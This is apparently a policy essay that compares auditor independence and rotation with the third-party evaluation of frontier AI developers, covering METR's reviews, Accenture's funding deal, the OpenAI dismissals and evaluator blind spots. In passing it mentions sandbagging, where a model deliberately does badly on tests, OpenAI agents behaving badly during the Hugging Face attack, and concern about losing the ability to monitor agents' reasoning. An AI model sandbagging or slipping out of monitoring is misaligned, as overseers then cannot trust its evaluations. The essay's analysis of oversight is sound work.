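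If so, these companies should have defaulted less often than others with the same observable characteristics, but they didn't. Investors also seemed doubtful, because when two companies had the same rating, they demanded a higher return from the one with the longer relationship. After the bonds were issued, Standard & Poor's was more likely to downgrade those of its long-standing clients but no more likely to upgrade them, which is what one would expect if the first ratings had been too generous.

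Mählmann offers two explanations. The agency may have been lenient with its best customers, or the companies may have learned to game the ratings. Each time a company shares private information, it sees how this affects its rating, and after several rounds it knows what to emphasise, what to leave out and how to appeal. By being candid at first, it can also earn a reputation for honesty that leads the agency to check less.

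In the second case, the agency's staff could be as strict as ever and the ratings would still become less accurate. The benefit of a long relationship was largest for companies with poor prospects that were about to borrow, which had the most to gain from a flattering rating. But those companies also had the most reason to pressure the agency, and Mählmann found no good way to separate the two explanations.

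A developer can learn from repeated reviews which arguments its evaluator accepts, even if the evaluator has no improper motive. People who discuss whether an evaluator has become too close to a developer tend to overlook this because they look at motives such as money or friendship. Anthropic has now been through five reviews with METR and has seen which arguments METR accepts and which it attacks. A developer could use this knowledge to produce better evidence, which is the point of a review, or to write a more persuasive report about an equally dangerous model.

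A returning evaluator has some defence against this because it remembers what the developer said before and can ask about anything now missing, as METR did in its second review of Anthropic.

### Changing the firm or changing the person

Rotation rules require a client to change either its audit firm or the engagement partner, the senior member of the firm in charge of the audit, after a set time. These two versions are very different remedies.

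| | Changing the firm | Changing the person in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the client | Mostly lost, apart from what the old firm hands over | Files and junior staff remain |
| Personal closeness to managers | Ends for everyone | Ends for one person, while colleagues stay |
| Wish to keep the client | Weaker as the limit approaches | Unchanged, because the firm still wants the work |
| Another qualified firm | Needed | Not needed |

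After Enron, the US Congress considered forcing companies to change audit firms. It chose a milder rule in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit to step aside after five years. Congress also asked GAO to study forcing companies to change firms.

GAO surveyed audit firms and companies, focusing on replies from 74 firms that each audited at least ten public companies, and from finance directors and audit committee chairs at about 200 of the Fortune 1000. At least 85% of each group thought the costs of changing audit firms would exceed the benefits. About 79% of the audit firms and companies thought a change raised the risk of a failed audit in the early years, when the new auditor was still learning how the company worked.

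The survey also gives a rough measure of the start-up cost that economic models of auditing depend on. From the most common answers, GAO estimated that a first-year audit costs the auditor 21% to 39% more than a later one. The client spends another 11% to 39% of the first-year fee helping the new auditor understand the business. Including the costs of marketing and choosing an auditor, the first year after a forced change would cost 43% to 128% more than a normal year.

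Those percentages apply to a small expense. Among the large companies whose accounts GAO checked, the audit fee averaged 0.04% of operating costs, so doubling it for one year would add little to them. Most audit firms said they currently absorbed the extra first-year cost because they expected to keep the client, but 87% thought they would pass it on under a time limit.

Nearly everyone GAO surveyed had a stake in whether rotation became mandatory. Audit firms stood to lose clients they had held for decades, and finance directors would have had to explain their business to a new auditor. GAO also interviewed investors, regulators and consumer advocates. Most of them opposed the rule for the time being, which makes the result harder to dismiss as self-interest. Still, these were opinions about a policy that hardly any of the companies had experienced. GAO said the benefits were harder to predict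 than the costs, and advised waiting to see how the 2002 reforms worked.

Rotation may weaken audits near the end of an auditor's term. About 59% of the audit firms surveyed said they would probably move their most knowledgeable staff to other clients as their term ran out, and acknowledged that this would raise the risk of a failed audit. Aier, Jones and Schroeder (2013) describe how an auditor that must leave anyway has less reason to fear annoying the client, so it can insist on corrections or warn that the company may fail, but may also lose interest in the work.

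In 2014 the European Union adopted a rule that public companies must normally change audit firm after ten years, although member states can allow a longer term if the company puts the audit out to tender. The American audit regulator also considered requiring firm rotation, but dropped the idea after opposition in Congress.

Changing only the partner looks more promising, though the best evidence comes from one country, China. Lennox, Wu and Zhang's *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* uses data rarely available elsewhere on the corrections auditors required before companies published their accounts. A correction is direct evidence that the auditor found something and insisted on changing it.

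Audits were better in the years immediately before and after a compulsory change of partner. Auditors required more corrections in the new partner's first year, which fits the idea that a new partner brings a fresh look. They also required more in the old partner's last year, probably because the old partner knew that a colleague would soon review the same accounts and might find problems that had been let pass.

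The second effect can occur even if the successor is no better than the person leaving, as long as the successor will read the file. But it might disappear if the successor had reason to stay quiet. CUHK Business School describes close connections between outgoing and incoming auditors in China as a reason to doubt that rotation works as intended.

China lets audit partners return to a former client after two years. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* finds that a return was more likely when the replacement partner had required large corrections shortly before the two years were up, so some companies may have asked for their old partner back because the new one was strict. Partners who returned tended to treat these clients more favourably.

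### Does rotation open the market?

Suppose four audit firms each have a quarter of all clients, and a new rule makes every client change firms. If the first firm's clients all move to the second, the second's to the third, the third's to the fourth, and the fourth's to the first, every client has a new auditor but each firm still has a quarter of the market. Rotation has ended every long relationship, but no new firm has entered, and the concentration index used earlier is still 2,500.

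By 2003 the four largest audit firms audited 78% of US public companies, which accounted for 99% of all public company sales. In a GAO survey of Fortune 1000 audit committee chairs, about 92% said their company used one of the four, and 94% of those would not realistically consider a smaller firm. The reason they most often rated very important was that smaller firms might not have the resources.

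Companies often have fewer than four firms to choose from. GAO gives the example of a company in a specialised industry that only three or four firms understand. Rotation rules out the current auditor. Another firm may be ineligible because it has done consulting work for the company, which the 2002 law bars auditors from doing. That leaves one or two candidates, and they know the company has no other options.

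Rotation could increase concentration. When a small firm reaches the term limit, some of its clients may move to a Big Four firm, but large companies leaving a Big Four firm are very unlikely to move to a small one. In GAO's survey, 54% of the firms with at least ten public clients thought rotation would reduce the number of firms competing for this work, and 14% thought it would increase it.

GAO also heard from 85 smaller firms, each with fewer than ten public clients. Of those that audited public companies, more than half were unsure whether they would keep doing so under such a rule, and 12% said they would stop. Fewer than a third of the smaller firms GAO contacted replied, so their answers may not be typical.

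However, about half of the larger group thought they would have more opportunities to compete. GAO accepted that more firms might eventually learn to audit additional industries if the work paid well enough. A time limit guarantees that contracts become available in a market where clients otherwise stay for decades, but a small firm can benefit only if it already has the people and the reputation to bid.

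Concentration may also affect how much rotation improves audits. *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) studied 273 Chinese companies that had to change audit partner between 2004 and 2011. Audits improved over the next three years, though not everywhere. They improved most in provinces where the audit market was not very concentrated and legal institutions were weak.

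The result for weak legal institutions makes sense if auditors elsewhere already had to worry about being sued. It is less clear why concentration matters. A new partner at one of many competing firms may have more to prove, or partners in a concentrated market may know each other too well to criticise one another's work. Little law governs frontier AI evaluation, which by this account would favour rotation, but the market is also highly concentrated, which would count against it.

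### What carries over to AI evaluation

Rotation limits in financial auditing are designed for engagements that take a year. Under the American rule, a partner leads about five audits of a client before stepping aside. METR reached that number with Anthropic in just over a year. Under a ten-year limit on firms, no AI evaluator would have to leave a developer until the early 2030s.

Whether to measure familiarity by the number of engagements or by years depends on why it is harmful. If an evaluator forms habits by repeating the same task, the number of engagements matters, and METR is already past the third visit, at which Ball and colleagues found a 57% higher risk of recalls. If the harm comes from friendships and career ties, which take years to develop, the relationship is still young. The inspection data can't separate these explanations, because investigators who had visited a factory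 more often had usually known it for longer.

METR's own record doesn't settle whether auditors who keep a client become less strict. METR agreed in all five reviews that the risk was low, but that could reflect either leniency or a risk that was in fact low. The later reviews were not obviously more lenient, and one corrected a mistake that METR had accepted two months earlier.

Nobody has data comparable to product recalls for checking these verdicts. Outsiders can't count catastrophes that didn't happen, and lesser incidents are rare and can go unnoticed for months, as one involving Opus 4.6 did. Repeating Ball and colleagues' study of medical devices would require many such incidents and a record of which people had evaluated each model beforehand.

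Rapid change in AI models weakens the usual objection to rotation, that a new auditor lacks knowledge of the client, because much of that knowledge would soon be out of date anyway. Meanwhile, personal relationships carry over from one model to the next, as does the developer's knowledge of what will satisfy a particular evaluator. In this respect, the case for rotation is stronger than in financial audit, where a client's accounting systems may stay the same for years.

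The shortage of replacements is a much greater obstacle to rotation. METR is the only evaluator publicly known to test AI systems on long unsupervised tasks. A rule that made a developer change evaluators for these tests would leave it without one until someone else learned to run them, and METR's departure would not by itself fund that learning.

Deception is the subject with the most evaluators to choose from. If Apollo, METR and Transluce took successive two-year terms with the same developer, Apollo could leave in 2029 and return in 2033, after four years away. By then, most of its old knowledge would be useless and many of its staff might have left, so it could bring a reasonably fresh view. But if Transluce moved into other work in the meantime, Apollo would return after only two years, the same gap that China requires of its audit partners. The developer would also know early who was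 coming back.

Changing the people within an evaluator avoids this problem. METR could replace two of its six staff at Anthropic every few months, so that the team always included both newcomers and people who remembered the previous assessment. Because METR keeps the embedded team's work from its other researchers, replacements from within METR would arrive without having absorbed the team's view of Anthropic. They would bring a fresher view than an audit partner who was promoted after working on the same account.

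Rotating individual auditors requires a large enough staff. If Apollo had to replace all six people it is placing at OpenAI, it would need about half of the rest of its January 2026 staff, including people with other skills. The smallest evaluators would find a rule about individuals hardest to follow, although they have the most to gain from a rule that opens up established relationships.

The FDA results suggest a less demanding form of rotation, in which an evaluator can return as long as a different one has done a review in between. OpenAI could do this with evaluators it already uses. Apollo could examine the monitoring systems that METR assessed last time, and METR could test Apollo's conclusions about training. Each would know that the other was going to read its work, and the same expectation seems to have made departing audit partners in China more careful. OpenAI's models would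 get a second look without the company having to search for a new evaluator, but all the work would stay with organisations it already knows.

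## Does the need to keep access soften AI evaluators?

An evaluator that hopes to work with a developer again has a reason to stay on good terms with it. METR wrote in its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report that it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the exercise and some smaller decisions.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wrote a private report for each company, each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. METR had needed companies' approval to publish some of its earlier evaluations. This time it only sent them a draft a week in advance, as a courtesy, and made minor edits in response.

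The companies still had a lot of control over what the public learned. Any of them could have withdrawn without an announcement any time before approving information for the report. They could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, so the report omits some interesting supporting details without a note.

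METR made other concessions on its own initiative. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

Dropping a weak claim about a side issue is ordinary editing. It becomes a problem if equally weak flattering claims stay in, and METR doesn't say whether it held flattering and unflattering claims to the same standard.

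Letting companies leave silently could mislead readers more. Suppose six companies had joined, and the two with the worst safeguards had left after reading their private reports. The public report could be accurate about the other four, yet readers would overestimate the industry's safeguards. Nothing suggests this happened, but outsiders couldn't have known if it had.

METR may have needed these concessions to get four competitors to take part. Buck describes a similar trade-off, in which comparisons between companies put pressure on them to behave better but also discourage them from sharing information. Buck's classification of risk assessments lists the Frontier Risk Report as one that deliberately makes companies very hard to compare.

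### Access as a kind of payment

Brundage and colleagues warn that because developers take part voluntarily, evaluators may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their access to future models. This resembles the pressure on auditors in DeAngelo's model, except that an unpaid evaluator risks losing access to the developer's systems rather than future fees.

Suppose an evaluator values its future access to a developer at 100 and thinks publishing a criticism would raise the chance of losing that access by five percentage points. Publishing then carries an expected loss of 5, and the calculation would be the same if the 100 were fees instead of access. The evaluator would still publish a major finding it valued at 50, but would drop a minor one it valued at 3.

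If evaluators soften their reports, they will therefore probably start by dropping small, uncertain criticisms, the kind METR says it sometimes left out. Each omission is easy to defend, but many together could give readers a much better impression of a company than the evaluator has.

Access is harder to replace than fees. An audit firm that loses a client can earn the same money elsewhere, but an evaluator that loses access to OpenAI's unreleased models can't get them from anyone else. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

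Some evaluators need access less than others. Buck says that Redwood Research doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers, so losing those relationships would be unfortunate but wouldn't threaten its existence. METR would lose more, since much of its recent work relies on confidential documents and unreleased models.

Having several clients may not protect an AI evaluator as well as it protects an audit firm. DeAngelo expected a large audit firm to resist pressure from one client for fear of losing the others, which want investors to trust their auditor. But if METR published embarrassing details about Google, Meta might hesitate to share its own. Developers that want the public to believe their safety claims still need a credible evaluator, which gives METR some bargaining power.

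An evaluator could also use the threat of a bad rating to get access. Buck discusses whether evaluators should mark down developers that withhold information, and cites AI Lab Watch, which rated AI companies on safety. It initially gave Google a poor security rating because Google had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind then said they found the ratings less credible. A developer's staff know more than the evaluator, so a low score based on missing information may only persuade them that the evaluator is wrong.

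Free use of models is somewhere between access and a fee. METR discloses that it uses a significant amount of free tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. The tokens a developer provides for testing its own model give METR little beyond the test, but free tokens for general engineering save METR money that it would otherwise have to raise from donors.

### Accenture's work for Anthropic

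Anthropic's agreement to embed staff from Accenture's Faculty involves fees as well as access. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026 that it would fund Accenture's work directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, which CNA says is meant to build capacity for such evaluations.

Spread evenly, that is $200 million a year from each company, nearly three times the total METR announced in August after six months of fundraising. Accenture is also investing its own money, so it presumably expects evaluation to become a substantial business.

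Accenture and Anthropic were already commercial partners. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reported that Accenture, which had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, would train 30,000 consultants to help businesses adopt Claude. Accenture and Anthropic also created a joint unit, the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, and Anthropic lists Accenture among the consulting firms that bring Claude to large enterprises.

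Accenture therefore has an interest in what its evaluators find, even if Anthropic pays them the same for any result. A finding that Claude is unsafe could make it harder for Accenture's consultants to persuade companies to use it. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note that Arthur Andersen earned millions from consulting for Enron while auditing its accounts. Andersen risked losing Enron's business, but Accenture could lose business from other companies as well as from Anthropic.

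On the day Anthropic announced the deal, the signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". AFP quotes three minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and it should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

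No frontier developer owns Accenture, and nobody has reported that its pay depends on its findings. But a firm that trains 30,000 people to promote a developer's product probably couldn't meet the condition about other business. The letter doesn't require evaluators to work for free, so a firm that Anthropic paid only for evaluation could meet all three conditions.

CNBC quotes Anthropic as saying that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation, and that it is paying Accenture because the work is important and urgent. In the long term, Anthropic wants pooled or government funding. On the choice of Accenture, ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic values the firm's understanding of how businesses use AI.

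Urgency is a good reason to pay an evaluator now instead of waiting for a public fund. It is a weaker reason to choose a business partner for the job, although few other organisations could supply staff on this scale. Accenture's experience with corporate customers is useful, but it comes from the same business that creates the conflict of interest.

The deal isn't exclusive on either side. Anthropic can compare Accenture's work with METR's, and Accenture can evaluate other developers, which would make it less dependent on Anthropic's fees. But evaluating OpenAI would raise the same problem, since Accenture also helps businesses adopt OpenAI's products.

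### METR's donors and staff

METR refuses company money, but AFP reports that critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and that it can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction.

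Substack writer Kevin Bass makes the most detailed version of the criticism. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Bass alleges that Anthropic shares held by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. Protos says it has not checked the claim.

Moskovitz has said that his Anthropic shares are entirely in a foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving appears on METR's public list of supporters, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds.

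Even if the money took the route Bass describes, that wouldn't show that it influenced a review. A donor whose foundation owns Anthropic shares might want a favourable report. To get one, the donor would have to make METR believe that future grants depended on it, and nobody has produced evidence of that. Still, METR's stated rules concern companies and their employees, so they don't obviously cover a donor who invests in a company. Publishing the amount each donor gives would help outsiders judge how much funding METR could afford to lose.

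Staff ties are easier to confirm. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its founder, Beth Barnes, worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Such overlap is partly unavoidable, because the people best able to review a frontier developer's work have often learned their skills at one.

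Koivula and Tlaie point out that such careers can compromise an evaluator in two ways. Someone who leaves a developer may still own shares in it that they can't yet sell, and an evaluator's employee may hope for a job at a company they are assessing. Even without shares or such hopes, someone who used to work at a developer may find it awkward to criticise former colleagues. A ban on company donations doesn't address any of these problems.

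### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk to it, as a dispute at OpenAI showed. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also helped investigate it.

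In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

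Balesni similarly wrote that OpenAI had said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He understood this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

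Wang wrote that OpenAI gave a different reason for dismissing her, which concerned access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI rejects the researchers' explanation. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

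OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outside commentators believed the researchers, but accepted that OpenAI might have good reasons that it could not easily share. METR, which knows at least some of what Korbak told it, declined to comment to NPR. It may have wanted to protect its relationship with OpenAI, but it may also have been respecting a confidentiality agreement or avoiding someone else's employment dispute.

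The dismissals could reduce what evaluators learn even if OpenAI's account is correct. In a post on X quoted by CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their phones for messages to outsiders. An employee who doesn't know what is allowed may say nothing. The evaluator could then miss a problem even if it were completely willing to criticise OpenAI.

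The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to withdraw from its work with METR. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations, and it kept METR, naming it in November as one of its four embedded assessors. This doesn't show how freely staff now talk to METR.

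### Rules that protect an evaluator's judgement

The AI Evaluator Forum published minimum conditions for independent evaluation when it launched in 2025. They cover access to models, payment that depends on results, and recusal of people with a conflict of interest. SecureBio says it follows its own principles, which build on this standard, in every model assessment.

METR has a separate conflict-of-interest policy. It tries to remove conflicts and, in each assessment, discloses any that remain, so readers can decide how far to trust the result. Disclosure works best for simple facts, such as a former employee's shares. It is harder to disclose that a team toned down a sentence because it wanted to work with the company again.

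A ban on result-based pay, such as the one OpenAI follows, has a similar gap. Suppose OpenAI pays every evaluator 100 per engagement and invites 90% back after a favourable report and 60% after a critical one. A critical report then lowers the evaluator's expected fees from the next engagement alone by 30, even though no contract ties pay to the findings.

Closing this gap would require limits on the developer's freedom to drop an evaluator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessments on terms agreed in advance, though it doesn't go as far as recommending such limits. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not remove a finding because it was unfavourable, and the evaluator would say whether any redaction affected its conclusions.

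The fixed schedule may be the most useful part of this arrangement for detecting pressure. If a report is due every three months, people will ask why one is missing, whereas nobody notices a missing report from an evaluator that publishes only occasionally. The schedule is less useful for detecting softened reports, because an evaluator could still publish a bland one on time.

Charnock and colleagues also propose that a senior employee be accountable for the developer's response, and that serious unresolved concerns go to the board. The evaluator could then appeal to someone other than the staff whose work it criticised.

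### A simulated evaluator that charges fees

Researchers can use simulations to study how fees affect evaluators, since they can't randomly assign real evaluators to take or refuse fees. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) models six AI companies competing for 51 groups of consumers over 40 monthly rounds. An evaluator publishes the companies' scores on benchmarks (standard tests), and the companies then decide what to improve. In the main version, language models make the decisions for the companies, their funders and a regulator.

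The researchers track the gap between a company's published benchmark score and how well the company satisfies consumers. Satisfaction depends on the company's true abilities, which are hidden variables in the simulation. The researchers average satisfaction across consumers, giving more weight to large groups and to those whose needs resemble what the benchmark measures. If a company scores 0.60 on a coding test and its weighted average satisfaction is 0.50, the score overstates satisfaction by 0.10.

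In one experiment, the evaluator becomes a business that lets companies pay to submit up to ten versions of a model in each round and counts only the best result. Even if all ten were equally good, random variation would put the best score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Paying companies also get early information about how new benchmarks weight different abilities.

The researchers compared two runs of this kind with matching runs in which the evaluator charged nothing. Averaged over all companies and benchmarks in the final round, the gap was 0.011 wider in the first comparison and 0.008 wider in the second. Both differences are small compared with the companies' starting abilities, most of which lie between 0.25 and 0.55.

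There are also only two comparisons. If fees made no difference and each comparison was equally likely to go either way, both would show a wider gap a quarter of the time. Dave and colleagues say that the runs indicate the direction of the effect but not its size. They had removed the usual delay in reporting scores to show the mechanism at its strongest.

Such findings can be unstable. In the same experiment, concentration among the AI companies fell in both runs with fees, but rose on average in 30 runs where simple rules replaced the language models. Given the number of runs, either change could be due to chance.

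The simulation also models a different problem from METR's, because its evaluator never withholds or softens findings to keep a client. The gap widens because companies buy extra attempts and better information, a concern about businesses that sell places on a ranking. Dave and colleagues give a real example, in which Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on the public ranking Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4.

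### Published criticism and missing findings

Evaluators publish criticism of AI companies and keep their access, which is the best evidence that the need for access doesn't silence them. In May 2026, METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate in a published review that Anthropic could have vetoed. In August, METR and Redwood published a report that revealed the scale of the Hugging Face attack and how badly OpenAI's agents had behaved. Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access in October, and OpenAI embedded METR in November.

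These cases show that developers tolerate some serious criticism, but not what would happen if METR concluded that a developer's overall risk was unacceptable. In each of its five reviews of Anthropic, METR agreed that the risk was low. And OpenAI had already disclosed the Hugging Face attack when METR investigated it, so refusing an outside report would have looked bad.

Developers could also end up with lenient evaluators without any evaluator changing its behaviour. Suppose half of evaluators are strict and half are lenient. If developers invite back every lenient evaluator but only half of the strict ones each round, then after three rounds only an eighth of the strict ones remain, and lenient evaluators make up about 89% of the field. The remaining evaluators could all truthfully report that nobody had ever pressured them, so it is worth asking which evaluators developers stopped inviting,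 as well as what the current ones publish.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* raises a related concern that evaluation on companies' terms will come to seem normal and narrow people's idea of what evaluation is for. Evaluators might then stop proposing questions they expect a developer to refuse, and there would be no redaction or veto to show that those questions had been dropped.

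Some of the missing evidence is in the private reports that METR wrote for each of the four companies in its pilot before it wrote the public one. With the companies' consent, a reader bound by confidentiality could compare these with the public report, list the criticisms that METR left out, and check whether it was as quick to drop weak claims that favoured the companies.

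## What is lost when few evaluators do the checking?

An evaluator that publishes everything it finds can still miss a serious flaw. A second evaluator might catch it, but only if the two tend to miss different things. If evaluators all tend to miss the same flaws, a developer could invite five and learn little more than it would from one.

### When a second evaluator helps

Suppose a model has a flaw, and each of two evaluators has a 60% chance of finding it. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so at least one finds it 84% of the time.

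Related misses make the second evaluator less useful. The correlation between them, ρ, is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the two evaluators always miss the same flaws. The chance that both miss is:

(1 − p)² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the probability of a double miss when the misses are unrelated. The second, the covariance, is how much more often the misses coincide than they would by chance. A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

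| Correlation of misses | Both miss | At least one finds the flaw | Second finds a flaw the first missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 84% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 72% | 30% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% |

The last column equals p(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the second evaluator's chance of catching a flaw the first one missed. A weaker evaluator with a different approach can then be the better choice. If it finds only 40% of flaws but its misses are unrelated to the first evaluator's, it raises the share of flaws found from 60% to 76%.

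Evaluators' misses can correlate even if they never speak to each other, because some flaws are harder for all of them to find. If half of all flaws are easy and half are hard, and each of two evaluators finds 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, each finds 60% overall. Both miss 1% of the easy flaws and 49% of the hard ones, which is 25% of the total, compared with 16% if all flaws were equally hard to find. The correlation between their misses is about 0.38.

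Nobody knows how correlated real AI evaluators are in the flaws they miss. A developer could measure this by training several flaws into a model and asking each evaluator to look for them, but no one appears to have published such a comparison of the main third-party evaluators.

### Shared views and shared evidence

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important ways AI causes harm. Miranda Bogen and two colleagues think that many evaluators are too close to the people they evaluate. As *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* summarises their argument, evaluators and frontier companies' employees often share professional and social networks and have similar ideas about what makes AI dangerous.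 Bogen and her colleagues fear that this could produce an ideological "monoculture" and weaken scrutiny.

People who work on AI safety also share forums, such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and career advice (Stanford HAI, 2024). Forecasts of much more capable AI help this community recruit. A good idea for a test can spread through it very quickly, but a problem that none of its members has thought of may go untested everywhere.

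This argument is plausible, but showing that evaluators share opinions doesn't show that they miss the same flaws. METR's staff probably agree with many of Anthropic's about which risks matter, and METR still criticized Anthropic's staff survey question by question. A shared outlook seems more likely to affect which questions evaluators ask than how carefully they check the answers.

Evaluators with no social ties can still share a blind spot if they rely on the same evidence. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), much of what researchers know about sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test, comes from reading the model's written reasoning. IAPS warns that competition may push developers towards models whose reasoning humans can't read. Every evaluator that depends on this evidence would then lose it at the same time.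 Similarly, Anthropic overlooked the January incident involving Opus 4.6, and a second reviewer with the same documents as METR would have missed it too.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, raised a related concern in a post on 13 September 2026. He welcomed embedded evaluators, then said that "this cannot be controlled by a handful of entities", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Can’t be controlled by a handful’*. It isn't entirely clear what he meant by "this". AFP took it to mean oversight, Anews' *Microsoft chief backs pacing AI, independent evaluators for superintelligence* (2026) took it to mean governance, and Hindustan Times took it to mean the development of powerful AI. Microsoft also has a commercial interest here, since Nadella used the same post to promote its approach of letting customers choose among models.

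Nadella asked for broad representation across countries and fields, including academia. If he meant in oversight, this is a better request than asking for more evaluators. A sixth AI safety nonprofit in California would probably miss many of the same flaws as the first five. A labour economist or a hospital safety inspector might find fewer flaws overall, but more of the ones the nonprofits miss.

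### What gets little scrutiny

Reuel and colleagues studied how developers and outsiders report on AI's social impacts. They collected 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They also interviewed ten people who work for model developers.

The researchers looked for evaluations of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who prepare data or moderate content. They scored each subject from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand what the evaluator did). Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

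The gap probably exaggerates how much better outsiders do. The researchers searched for third-party work on each subject, mostly in peer-reviewed papers, so an outsider who ignored a subject didn't lower the average, but a developer who ignored it scored zero. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, so a bad test described in detail can still score well.

The clearest gap is in reporting on labour. Only about 15 of the developers' 186 reports (8.06%) mentioned data and moderation work, and third parties published almost nothing on it because they depend on developers for the facts. Reporting on environmental impact was once more common but fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023. One interviewee said that companies report nothing on this subject because they don't want to look bad. Another said that developers often run evaluations only if they help sell the product,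 affect business metrics or are compulsory.

Third parties tend to evaluate popular models. They have paid most attention to American models and then to Chinese ones, so models from elsewhere may reach users with very little outside scrutiny of their social effects.

Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations with METR, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute because these concerned other subjects, such as biosecurity. So the evaluators with the best access to developers rarely study the subjects that other outsiders most need inside information about. An evaluator embedded at a developer could ask how many people label the developer's data and what they earn, but no assignment announced so far at OpenAI or Anthropic is about this.

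### Is the agenda too focused on catastrophe?

Critics think evaluators, and the policymakers who want to use them, focus too much on catastrophic risk. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) made this complaint about draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute. The draft covered only deliberate misuse, especially for weapons, and left out bias, discrimination and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

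*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* goes further and argues that this focus puts developers' priorities ahead of harms that people already suffer. One example is a draft bill from Anthropic that would let the government act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A hiring tool that unfairly rejected thousands of applicants might never come close to that threshold.

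The paper also argues that evaluators should look at how people use a model. A company might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the second use may need an independent evaluation. Tests of the model alone would not show whether managers follow its recommendations blindly. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) similarly argues that fixed benchmarks and short tests reveal little about how AI performs in practice or whom it affects.

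The reply is that assessing catastrophic risks requires scarce specialists. Hardly anyone can judge whether an unreleased model would help somebody make a pathogen, and waiting to learn from an attack would be reckless. Evaluators have limited money, people and time, as UK AISI notes, so they have to choose what to examine first.

This is a good reason for SecureBio's virologists to keep working on viruses. It is a weaker reason to concentrate most public money and new laws on the same few risks, because an expert on hiring discrimination couldn't do the virologists' work anyway. The two agendas compete more for funding and developers' attention than for staff.

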